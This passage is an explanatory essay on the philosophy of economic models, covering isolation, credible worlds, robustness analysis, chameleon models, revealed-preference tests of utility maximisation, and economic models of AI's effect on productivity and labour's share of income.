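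### Isolation, and Cartwright's objection

Mäki answers that a model can teach us about the world by isolating one cause. The assumptions that exclude other causes can be false to any degree, as long as the assumptions about the isolated cause are true. On this view, leaving guarantees out of the used-car model does no harm, but the model would fail if real owners knew no more about their cars than buyers do.

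Cartwright agrees with part of this. She compares a good model to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo made the plane as smooth as he could because he wanted to know what the earth's pull contributes to the motion, and friction would have hidden it. The experiment is therefore not flawed just because ordinary slopes are rougher. If a model's false assumptions only remove other causes in this way, we can learn from its result about a tendency that also operates outside the model.

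But economists add many assumptions to their models for a different reason, which is that they could not derive results without them. Economists have few general principles that they all accept, such as that people maximise utility and that markets reach an equilibrium. In her lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) quotes the economist Jonathan Gruber, who tells his students at MIT that economists explain a wide variety of things "with very few pretty basic assumptions". Her earlier essay suggests that these are not enough. A few abstract principles imply little about jobs or prices, so a modeller who wants to prove something about them has to add many details about an imaginary economy. Cartwright counted about sixteen assumptions in the first and simplest of the six economies that Pissarides describes.

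Her main example is a model Robert Lucas built to explain why output often rises with the money supply. Everyone in his economy lives for two periods and can work only in the first. Nobody can store goods or leave an inheritance. The old spend their money in two separate markets, and chance determines how many of the young work in each. A young worker who sees a high price cannot tell whether the money supply has grown or her market has fewer workers, so she works somewhat harder in either case, and output rises with the money supply.

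Omitting other influences on output from this economy is like smoothing the plane. But assuming that there are exactly two markets, or that people live for exactly two periods, doesn't remove any disturbing cause. Lucas made these assumptions so that he could solve the equations, which hold only for an economy with this structure. Cartwright argues that we cannot learn from the proof alone whether workers who cannot tell the two kinds of price rise apart would raise output in most economies or only in one arranged like Lucas's.

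She illustrates the problem with a flawed physics experiment. Suppose we want to know how a body moves when no force pushes it along. We remove almost all the friction, but for convenience we keep the body on the surface of a sphere. Its inertia and the shape of the surface together make it travel round the sphere in a circle. We might wrongly conclude that undisturbed bodies move in circles, when on a flat table this one would have gone straight.

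A real experiment can go wrong in this way too, but the experimenter often has good reason to think that the details of her set-up make no difference. An economist working with a model has less reason to think so, because she can often see that the proof uses them. Cartwright says she does not see how a result that depends on such details can be evidence about real economies. She recommends more rigour, with economists working out exactly which assumptions a proof needs and how far they can relax them before the result changes.

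The used-car model shows both the force of this objection and a possible answer to it. Leaving out guarantees removes a cause, but setting k at 1.5 and assuming that the worst car is worthless do not. The total collapse of the market depends on both of these last two assumptions. However, the formula ka/(2 − k) shows how it depends on them, so we can ask what k and a are in a real market.

### Credible worlds

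Sugden thinks "isolation" wrongly describes what Akerlof did, and also what the economist Thomas Schelling did in a well-known model. Schelling asked his readers to scatter two kinds of coin over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. The coins stand for people of two groups, such as black and white residents of a city. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until no discontented coins remain. The board usually ends up sharply divided between the two kinds, even though a coin can be content when most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

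If Schelling's checkerboard is an isolation, we should be able to say what he left out of a real city to get it. Sugden asks what we would have to remove from Norwich to turn it into a checkerboard, and can't find an answer. He concludes that Schelling made up a new city rather than stripping down a real one.

Schelling wanted readers to believe something about American cities, and Akerlof something about real markets. These claims can't be deduced from their models, even if we add every assumption to the result as a condition. Schelling's result would then be that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two colours, moved to the nearest suitable square and so on, their city would become segregated. As Sugden points out, that is a theorem, and it isn't about any real city.

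Sugden argues that we reason from a model to the world by induction, as we do from one real case to another. Somebody who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because the cities seem alike in the ways that matter. He suggests that we can treat Schelling's checkerboard model as one more city. The inference is stronger if the model is credible, meaning that it describes a world that could be real, given what we know about how things work. He compares a credible model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions should fit what we know about real causes, and they should be consistent with each other. For example, a modeller should not assume that the same person is highly intelligent in one market and foolish in another.

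This account's weakness is that people often find false stories credible. Sugden argues that since segregation appears both on the board and in real cities, the same causes may be responsible. But laws or banks that kept black families out of certain districts would also produce segregated cities. That story is at least as credible as Schelling's, and the two have very different policy implications. To choose between them, we would need evidence from outside both models about why people live where they do. Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility, and that nobody has really succeeded in justifying induction.

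Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, thinks the two views are compatible. He argues that a modeller builds an imaginary system and studies it in place of the real one, so whether the imaginary system resembles the real one is always a further question. On this view, Schelling could have made up his city and still used it to isolate a cause.

Such models also have a more modest use, which Hausman calls conceptual exploration. Schelling's board is a counterexample to the common assumption that a sharply divided city must contain either strong prejudice or a deliberate policy, and a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic. Akerlof likewise refuted the idea that goods will always reach buyers who value them more than their owners do. In 2000 Sugden thought Akerlof and Schelling were clearly doing more than this, because they spent so many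 pages on real examples. He later wrote that he regretted calling their approach clearly realist, and that many modellers see their work as conceptual exploration. If that is all a modeller has done, we have learned that something could happen but still have to find out whether it does.

### Robustness analysis

Economists often publish papers that change one assumption in an old model and get the same result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that this is a sensible way to deal with false assumptions. A physicist can in principle use a fundamental theory to calculate how much error an idealisation introduces. Economists have no such theory, so they change the assumption and check whether the result still holds.

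Kuorikoski and colleagues sort assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the cause that interests the modeller, such as car owners knowing more than buyers. Galilean assumptions remove other causes, such as guarantees. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, such as the assumption that every quality between 0 and 1 is equally common. Guarantees are a separate cause, so we have no reason to doubt a result just because it disappears when we add them back. But if it disappears when we change how the qualities are distributed, it may have come from the mathematics and not from what owners know. Cartwright had complained that economists rarely test the assumptions that most need it. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply with a case from geographical economics, the study of where firms and workers settle, in which modellers did change their tractability assumptions.

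Their case for the method starts from measurement. Scientists became convinced that molecules exist partly because several different ways of counting them gave the same answer, and unrelated techniques are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three techniques gives a false positive one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will give a false positive together less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if a single shared fault produces all their errors, all three will be wrong together one time in five, and the second and third techniques add no evidence.

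The table of used-car markets is a small robustness analysis. The total collapse is fragile, since it disappears if k is 2.2 or if the worst car is worth £2,000. But owners' extra knowledge doesn't increase the number of sales in any row, and in some rows it keeps the best cars off the market. This weaker claim is closer to what Akerlof needed, since real used cars do sell.

The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) argue in *Buyer beware* that economists and biologists have greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis, and that it is a method for discovering hypotheses, not for confirming them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, identify two arguments behind this view. One is that a theorem shared by several models cannot specify a causal mechanism. The other is that the models are rarely independent, because a modeller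 who changes one assumption usually keeps the rest.

The table has this fault because, in every row, buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer. Suppose instead that they forget that the owners of good cars may hold them back, so they value any car on offer at 1.5 times the average of all cars, or £7,500. If they pay that price, three quarters of the cars sell, even with k at 1.5 and a worthless worst car. The cars they buy are worth only £5,625 to them on average. They may learn from this in time, but a family that buys a car every ten years learns slowly. We could add a hundred rows with different values of k and a and get consistent results, but we would learn nothing about what buyers believe.

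Kuorikoski and colleagues had already granted in 2010 that the variants of a model share many assumptions, and that robustness analysis is not empirical confirmation in any straightforward sense. Their claim concerns one assumption at a time. If a result survives when we change a false assumption, the falsity of that assumption is no reason to reject the result. *Economics as robustness analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2007) had made the same point earlier. This seems right, and it answers Cartwright for the assumptions that somebody has varied. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova are also right that the assumptions nobody has varied are as doubtful as before. We can test some of these directly. For example, we could ask people shopping for a used car what they think the average one is worth, and compare their answers with what mechanics find.

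### Chameleon models

All of these accounts concern an economist who wants to know what her model shows, whereas Pfleiderer complains about people who would rather not know. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes his description of how a chameleon model comes about. It starts as a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to have some relation to the real world and whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers immediately dismiss them. Building one is fine, and the author may only want to explore what follows from the assumptions. The problem arises when other people cite the conclusion as a finding about the real economy.

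Suppose an economist cites the used-car model in support of a law that requires an inspection before every sale. A critic objects that many dealers already offer guarantees and that few cars on the market are worthless. The economist replies that every model simplifies, and that this one is only meant to illustrate a principle. That would be a good reply if he then stopped using the model to support the law. But if he goes back to the minister the next day and says economists have shown that used-car markets collapse without inspections, he has turned the model into a chameleon, which he presents as a description of the market when he gives advice and as an illustration when someone examines its assumptions.

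Pfleiderer lists several arguments that people use to defend such models from criticism. Some appeal to Friedman, but he excused false assumptions only in theories that predict well, and nobody knows whether an untested model does. Others praise the elegant mathematics or point out that the assumptions are standard in the literature, but neither is a reason to think the assumptions are true of the market in question.

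Another of these arguments is that all models deserve equal standing until there is a definitive test, but economists can build a model for almost any conclusion. With k at 1.5 and a worthless worst car, the market collapses and the law looks necessary, while with k at 2.2 every car sells and the law looks pointless. If both models deserve equal standing, neither gives the minister a reason to act. She would learn more by comparing repair bills for cars bought used with those for similar cars still with their first owners.

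## Does the claim that people maximise utility rule anything out?

The owners and buyers in Akerlof's model, like the people in most economic models, choose whatever gives them the most utility. Unless economists say more about what utility is, this assumption rules nothing out, because some utility function fits anything a person could do. If they add a few simple assumptions about utility, a person's choices on two shopping trips can be enough to refute it. Economists still disagree about whether such a refutation would count.

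### A utility function for any history

Suppose Anna takes the bus to work on Monday and walks on Tuesday. If we give utility 1 to the history "bus, then walk" and utility 0 to every other history, Anna has maximised utility. If she had walked on Monday and taken the bus on Tuesday, we would have given the 1 to that history instead. The same construction works for a stone rolling down a hill, if we give utility 1 to the path it took.

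We can't use this construction to predict what Anna will do on Wednesday. "Bus, walk, bus" and "bus, walk, walk" both fit what she has done so far, and we won't know which to give utility 1 until she has left home. We could write a utility function in advance by starting from a model that does make predictions, such as the rule that Anna walks when it is dry, and giving utility 1 to whatever the rule predicts. But all the predictions would then come from the rule about the weather, and adding that Anna maximises utility would not change them.

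To give the claim content, economists limit what utility may depend on. In the standard theory of consumers, it depends only on how much of each good a person gets, not on the date or on what she chose. They also assume that her utility function is stable, so the same function has to account for all the choices they are studying. They usually assume, too, that she prefers more to less. Otherwise a function that gave every basket of goods the same number would make every purchase optimal.

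A formula in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) shows why the stability of a utility function matters so much. Suppose somebody claims that y = kx for some number k. If k has to be the same for every observation, two observations can refute the claim. For example, if y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, then k would have to be both 2 and 2.5. But if k can change from one observation to the next, we can always set it to y/x, and the claim fits any data in which x is never zero. Similarly, if a person's utility function can change with every choice, the claim that they maximise utility fits anything they choose.

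### From choices to preferences

In 1938 Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that did not use the concept of utility. Economists now call its main condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if Anna buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she must not buy the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose Anna buys only apples and pears. In week 1 apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, and in week 2 the prices are swapped. The table shows what two baskets cost each week and which one she buys.

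| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | 1 apple and 2 pears | 2 apples and 1 pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | £4 | £5 (bought) |

Each week Anna could buy the other week's basket for less than she spends. In week 1 she buys 1 apple and 2 pears, although she could buy 2 apples and 1 pear and have £1 left for a third apple. Since she prefers more to less, her choice implies that the basket she buys gives her strictly more utility than 2 apples and 1 pear. Her choice in week 2 implies the reverse. No stable utility function that depends only on fruit and increases with the amount of fruit can fit both choices.

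If we swap the two purchases, the violation disappears. Anna now spends £4 on 2 apples and 1 pear in week 1, when the other basket costs £5. In week 2 she spends £4 on 1 apple and 2 pears, and again the other basket costs £5. She could not have afforded the other basket in either week, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two.

A utility function that fits the swapped purchases is easy to find. Let the utility of a apples and b pears be a + 2b or 2a + b, whichever is smaller. In week 1 a basket costs a + 2b pounds, so nothing Anna can buy for £4 has a utility above 4. Two apples and one pear have a utility of exactly 4, so she can't do better. The same reasoning works for week 2, when a basket costs 2a + b pounds.

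Samuelson's condition compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss preferences that run in a circle. Suppose Anna spends £2 on one piece of fruit each week. First she buys an apple when a pear costs £1 and a plum £3. Then she buys a pear when a plum costs £1 and an apple £3. Finally she buys a plum when an apple costs £1 and a pear £3. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they imply that she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to rule out circles of any length.

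Most researchers now test a version called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let xᵢ be the basket that a person buys on occasion i, and pᵢ the list of prices she faces, so that pᵢ·xⱼ is what basket xⱼ would have cost on that occasion. She directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ. She reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. GARP requires that whenever she reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, xᵢ was not cheaper than xⱼ when she bought xⱼ, so pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

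Anyone who maximises a stable utility function and prefers more to less satisfies GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved a converse in 1967, and Hal Varian restated it in terms of GARP in 1982. Afriat's theorem is that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function u such that u(xᵢ) ≥ u(x) for every basket x that cost no more than xᵢ on occasion i. "Concave" means roughly that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the average of their separate utilities.

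The theorem makes the claim testable in practice, because a computer can quickly check a list of prices and purchases for circles, whereas nobody could try infinitely many utility functions one at a time. The theorem also shows which parts of the usual theory have no empirical content of their own. If any increasing utility function fits somebody's purchases, a concave one does too, so purchases from ordinary budgets can never be evidence against concavity alone.

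### How consistent are people?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and someone who makes dozens of choices can easily fail it through one small slip. Afriat therefore proposed a score between 0 and 1, the critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest fraction to which we can shrink all of a person's budgets and have no violations left. Anna's two original purchases score 0.8, because 80 percent of her £5 would have been just enough to buy the basket she passed up. A trader with access to the other week's prices could also profit from her inconsistency. He could buy each basket for £4 and sell it to her for £5, making £2 from the £10 she spends. A similar idea lies behind arguments that rational agents must maximise expected utility.

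In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online. In each round, the computer drew a line on a graph, and the participant picked a position on it that set how many points went into each of two accounts. The slope of the line determined how many points the participant had to give up in one account to add a point to the other. Only one account would pay out, and each had an even chance. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and the participant received €0.25 for every point in that round's winning account.

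The average score was 0.881, so participants' budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove every violation. Choi and colleagues report in an appendix that 22.8 percent of participants had no violations and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold that Varian had suggested. Provided that participants cared only about the points, the choices of more than three quarters of them refute the claim that they maximise a stable utility function exactly. To judge whether they do so approximately, we need to know how well somebody could score without trying to maximise anything.

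GARP can be very easy to satisfy. If prices never change and Anna's income rises every year, for example, nothing she buys can violate GARP, provided she spends all her income, because she could not have afforded this year's basket in any earlier year. Even when prices change, a test based on only a few choices may be weak. Suppose Anna has £5 in each of the two weeks in the table, can buy fractions of a fruit, and picks any point on her budget line with equal probability. She violates GARP only if each week's basket is affordable in the other week. One third of each week's budget line meets this condition, so she has a one in nine chance of violating GARP. If a thousand such shoppers took the test, nearly 900 would appear to be maximising utility.

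In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, the economist Stephen Bronars (1987) used random choosers like these to measure how demanding a test is. The larger the share of them who violate GARP, the more we learn when a real person passes. The Dutch experiment was very demanding by this standard. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, and all of them violated GARP. The simulated people scored 0.659 on average, and only about 5 percent scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. Most participants were therefore much more consistent than they would have been if they had chosen at random.

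Consistent choices can still be poor ones. Someone who always puts all her points in the first account scores a perfect 1, even though those points are often the more expensive. Her choices fit a utility function that counts only the first account, but that is a strange function for someone who is equally likely to be paid from the second. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. Since the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, it should not matter which is which, so they added a mirror image of each of a person's 25 choices, with the accounts and their prices swapped. The average score fell to 0.733. If the apples and pears Anna bought were the two accounts, week 2 would be the mirror image of week 1, so her choice in week 1 would be a violation on its own. With this extra restriction on what utility can depend on, the theory can rule out a single choice.

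A high consistency score is also weak evidence about how people decide. Someone who always puts equal numbers of points in the two accounts scores 1 without weighing anything up. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Geoffroy de Clippel and others in which people whose choices fitted a utility function were often following simple rules that produce such choices.

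If consistency came from a general skill at making decisions, people who are consistent in one setting should be consistent in others. Choi and colleagues found some support for this. Among households with similar income and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher for consistency had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly on 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They compared each customer's consistency score in 22 choices like the Dutch ones with her score for 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases. The averages were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, scores on three kinds of task were correlated, but none of the correlations was above about 0.4.

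The supermarket scores rest on more assumptions than the experimental ones. To calculate them, Chen and colleagues had to assume that a customer's taste for meat and vegetables did not depend on what else she bought. Testing all 24 months together also assumes that her tastes stayed the same for two years. Someone who wants more meat in winter may violate GARP without being confused. The researchers did find that consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, discounts and the time of day.

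### Could any behaviour refute the hypothesis?

Terence Hutchison brought Popper's ideas into economics in a 1938 book. He argued that the propositions of pure economic theory rule out no conceivable event and so contain no information about the world. He wanted economists to make claims that observation could, at least in principle, contradict. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) meets this requirement for consumers, since it specifies exactly which purchases would contradict the theory that they maximise utility.

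The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that no test could verify or refute the hypothesis "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". We can't verify it because we can never examine every decision-maker, and we can't refute it because someone who isn't maximising one thing may be maximising another, and there are infinitely many things to check. Boland, who used "tautology" in the logician's narrow sense, did not think the hypothesis was one, because a person who maximised nothing would make it false. But if he was right that no observation could contradict the hypothesis, it would still have no empirical content.

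His argument fails, because a single observation can sometimes rule out infinitely many possibilities. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give the example of a claim that everybody breathes in, during their first year, some air pollutant that makes all who breathe it so early completely bald by 25. One thirty-year-old with a full head of hair refutes the claim, without any need to test the pollutants one by one. Similarly, if Anna strictly prefers apples to pears, and likes pears at least as much as plums and plums at least as much as apples, then any utility function V for her would need V(apple) > V(pear) ≥ V(plum) ≥ V(apple). No numbers satisfy this, so, as Mongin points out, her circular preferences rule out every utility function together.

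Boland later explained that he had been thinking of how economists defend the hypothesis. When a critic shows that one utility function does not fit, the defender can propose another. But if Anna's choices form a circle, no other function of the same goods will fit them. The defender has to describe the goods differently or say that Anna's tastes have changed. Either way, the defender is then making a weaker claim than the one GARP tests.

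The economist Bruce Caldwell replied to Boland in 1983. As Dasgupta and colleagues report, he agreed that nobody could test the hypothesis, but thought this was because it does not specify what people maximise. He compared it to a claim that people maximise "glitch", a thing nobody can identify. He also argued that a failed test of revealed preference would be inconclusive, because the person's tastes or information might have changed between choices. His first point is mistaken. GARP tests only whether the same function of the same goods accounts for all the choices, so we don't need to know what glitch is. His second point is right about the claim that people maximise something, but not about a version that also says their tastes are stable.

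Dasgupta and colleagues think a deeper problem is that an observer cannot be sure what a person's options are. They describe a man who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who ignores the weather sees him choose differently from the same menu and concludes that he has no stable preference. If we describe his options as "stew on a cold day", "salad on a hot day" and so on, a single ranking fits everything he does. They also adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a party guest takes an apple from a tray of several apples and oranges, but takes an orange when only one apple is left. He might prefer apples but think it rude to take the last one.

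Redescribing a person's options can remove any violation of utility maximisation, because infinitely many features of a situation might matter to someone. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that observers who don't control the whole setting can never refute the maximisation hypothesis on its own, because they always test it together with an assumption about how the person sees her options. As Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge, scientists face a version of this problem with any hypothesis. An astronomer who sees a planet in the wrong place can blame the theory of gravity, the telescope or an undiscovered planet.

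This is correct, but some new descriptions are much better than others. The weather explanation predicts that the man will order stew on a cold day in July, which we can test. If we instead describe his options as "stew on a day when he ate stew" and "salad on a day when he ate salad", we predict nothing and are back with the utility function that fits any history. Anyone who rescues the hypothesis with a new description should therefore say what else that description implies about the person's behaviour. Cartwright asks the same of economists who say that some other cause interfered with a tendency.

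A person's choices can look inconsistent even when her preferences over outcomes are stable. In one of the games that Dasgupta and colleagues describe, a player picks option a when she can choose from a, b and c, but picks c when b is no longer available, because her opponent's plans change. While b is available, he can rule out c, because b never gives her less than c and sometimes gives her more. He then picks his best reply to b, and option a gives her the most against that reply. Once b is gone, he can no longer rule out c. One of his replies gives him 10 if she plays c and loses him nothing if she doesn't, so he switches to it, and c becomes her best option. Utility maximisation therefore implies consistent choices only when a person's options lead to fixed outcomes or fixed gambles, which is one reason why the main tests use shopping budgets and lotteries.

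### Preference, welfare and the mind

A utility function that fits somebody's choices may not measure how well off she is. Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that economists too often assume it does. If we define a person's interests by her choices, anybody who chooses consistently will seem to be pursuing her own interests, even someone who gives away all her money.

In one of Sen's examples, two boys, A and B, find a large apple and a small one. A invites B to choose, and is annoyed when B takes the large one. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because A has the apple he would have chosen. The reply is unconvincing, because A would have taken the small apple only out of good manners.

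Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect choices. With sympathy, another person's good fortune makes you better off. With commitment, you choose something you expect to leave you worse off, because you think it is right. Both can produce choices that satisfy GARP, so we can't tell from a high score which is at work. But the difference matters to an economist who wants to know whether a policy makes people better off. If the first boy's choice reflects commitment, getting the small apple is not best for him.

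Sen objects to inferring from people's consistent choices that they pursue their own welfare. His argument doesn't undermine the tests of consistency themselves. An economist can safely say that people maximise utility if she means that their choices fit some stable ranking, which she can check. If she means that they pursue their own welfare, she needs separate evidence. Someone who defends the second claim with evidence for the first is doing much the same thing as the users of chameleon models whom Pfleiderer describes.

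One response is to give up any claim about people's minds. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued that standard economics is a theory of choice alone. On their view, a utility function compactly describes what somebody chooses, and economists test it against choices. Brain scans and reports of happiness can't refute it, because it isn't about either. An economist writing for Econlib (2006) partly agreed, since a discovery about cats could not refute a theorem about prime numbers. But he thought Gul and Pesendorfer came close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

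Their position is easiest to defend when an economist only wants to predict choices in settings like those she has already studied. Even then, evidence from outside economics may help her choose between theories that fit the same past purchases but predict different new ones. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure could reveal some of its content.

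The party guest shows how such evidence can help. His choices so far fit good manners, but they also fit a belief that the last apple on a tray is usually bruised. These explanations imply different choices if he were alone with the tray, so an observer could eventually tell them apart by watching him choose. Asking him would be quicker, and his answer would be some evidence even though he might not tell the truth.

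## Do economic models of advanced AI assume their conclusions?

Economists can test a theory of shoppers against what shoppers buy. Nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do most of the work, so models of one have to rely much more on assumptions. Some critics think these models repeat the fault that Schumpeter found in Ricardo, because their conclusions only restate their assumptions.

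Four models are good tests of this complaint. Economists have used them to argue that AI will add little to output over ten years, that wages will become a tiny share of income, that people will always have work worth paying for, and that AI systems with their own goals will cause their owners only modest losses. For each model, we can look for the assumption that produces the result, ask whether someone who doubts the result would accept that assumption, and see what happens without it.

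### Acemoglu's productivity formula

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. His formula is:

productivity gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

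Suppose a country spends £1,000 on production, including £50 on tasks that AI can help with. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14 percent, the country saves £7, or 0.7 percent of its spending, and can use the money to produce more. This calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole.

Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that one group estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and another that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The second group had studied computer vision, not language models. The International Center for Law & Economics reports in *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) that he estimated a gain of less than 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent.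 Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he now expects a similar gain of about 0.55 percent, with GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher. Walsh notes in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. For large changes, the effect on output also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch to an input that has become cheaper. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of an input leads firms to use about 2 percent more of it relative to the others. The table shows how much output rises when AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5 percent of spending.

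| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Cost falls by 14% | Cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 45% |

We can use the formula with little knowledge of how the tasks fit together if the saving is 14 percent. For a saving of 90 percent, the formula gives 4.5 percent, which could be far too low. Acemoglu's modest result therefore depends on small savings as well as on a small number of tasks.

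Later estimates of both inputs are higher. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figures with some that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in January 2026. Both put the share of the wage bill that AI could affect, or already affected, at just under a fifth. But in the 2022 and 2023 experiments that Acemoglu used, an hour-long task took about 45 minutes with AI, whereas Anthropic estimated from conversations in late 2025 that it took about 6 minutes. Anthropic also didn't reduce its wage-bill figure to allow for unprofitable uses, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must think it worthwhile.

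In Acemoglu's formula, saving a quarter of the labour time on a task cuts its total cost by about 14 percent if labour is a little over half of the cost, and saving nine tenths of the time cuts it by about 51 percent. If AI makes the larger saving across 20 percent of the economy, productivity rises by about 10 percent over ten years, or roughly 1 percent a year. Anthropic's estimate was 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails and for new bottlenecks. The time saved per task and the share of the economy affected can therefore account for almost the whole disagreement.

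Neither set of inputs is very reliable. People presumably bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and Anthropic has an interest in high estimates. Acemoglu's evidence came from proper experiments, but with AI systems that are now several generations old. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used his formula with inputs in between. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, it estimates that AI will affect 10 percent of GDP at first and 15 percent within two decades, and that savings in labour costs could rise from 25 to 40 percent. If labour is again a little over half of costs, the gain is about 1.4 percent at first and 3.4 percent later.

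National statistics may eventually settle the matter. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an annual average of 1.4 percent over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). If AI caused half of the difference, it produced about as large a gain in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas also sees signs of AI in the latest figures, though he saw none in earlier ones. But The Decoder warns that the data are noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure may explain the growth. Brynjolfsson's figure also measures output per unit of labour, which can rise because firms buy more equipment.

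Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within ten years won't accept that firms can profitably use it for only 5 percent of tasks, so the formula gives her little reason to change her mind. But she can use it to work out what she has to defend. A productivity gain of 7 percent would require a saving of 14 percent on half of the economy, or of 70 percent on a tenth of it. She could also argue that the formula omits too much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, if AI helped scientists invent a new drug, the benefit would not appear as a saving on any task that people do today.

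### Machines that can replace any worker

Acemoglu's estimate is for AI systems similar to today's. Other economists assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they usually mean machines that can do any work a person can. This assumption is hard to think through. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what such a world would be like.

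In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate in fewer and fewer hands. They think he was wrong about the past, because workers are more valuable when they have more machines to use, so wages rise as the rich invest. They argue that once machines can replace workers entirely, investment no longer raises wages, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

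In the simplest model of machines that can replace workers, output is AK + BL, where K machines each produce A and L workers each produce B. If workers are paid the value of what they produce, labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL). Suppose workers produce £100 billion of goods. Labour's share is 50 percent if machines produce another £100 billion, 10 percent if they produce £900 billion, and 1 percent if they produce £9,900 billion. Workers earn £100 billion in all three cases, so a falling share doesn't by itself make them poorer.

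This result comes close to restating its assumption. If machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them, the machines will of course earn more in total. Trammell makes the same point by comparing the result to the fact that non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

Economists often use a more general formula in which the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (AK/BL) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, A and B are their productivities, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is below 1, machines and workers are complements, and labour's share of income rises as AK grows relative to BL. The table gives labour's share.

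| Elasticity of substitution, σ | AK/BL = 1 | AK/BL = 9 | AK/BL = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Infinite (output is AK + BL) | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The past looks more like the top of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. They accept this finding, so their forecast depends on AI moving the economy from the top of the table to the bottom. Evidence about existing machines can't show whether that will happen. In January 2026 they added a note explaining that by "full automation" they meant that machines could make every good or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes their conclusion that labour's share will go to zero (Albrecht (2026),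 *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*).

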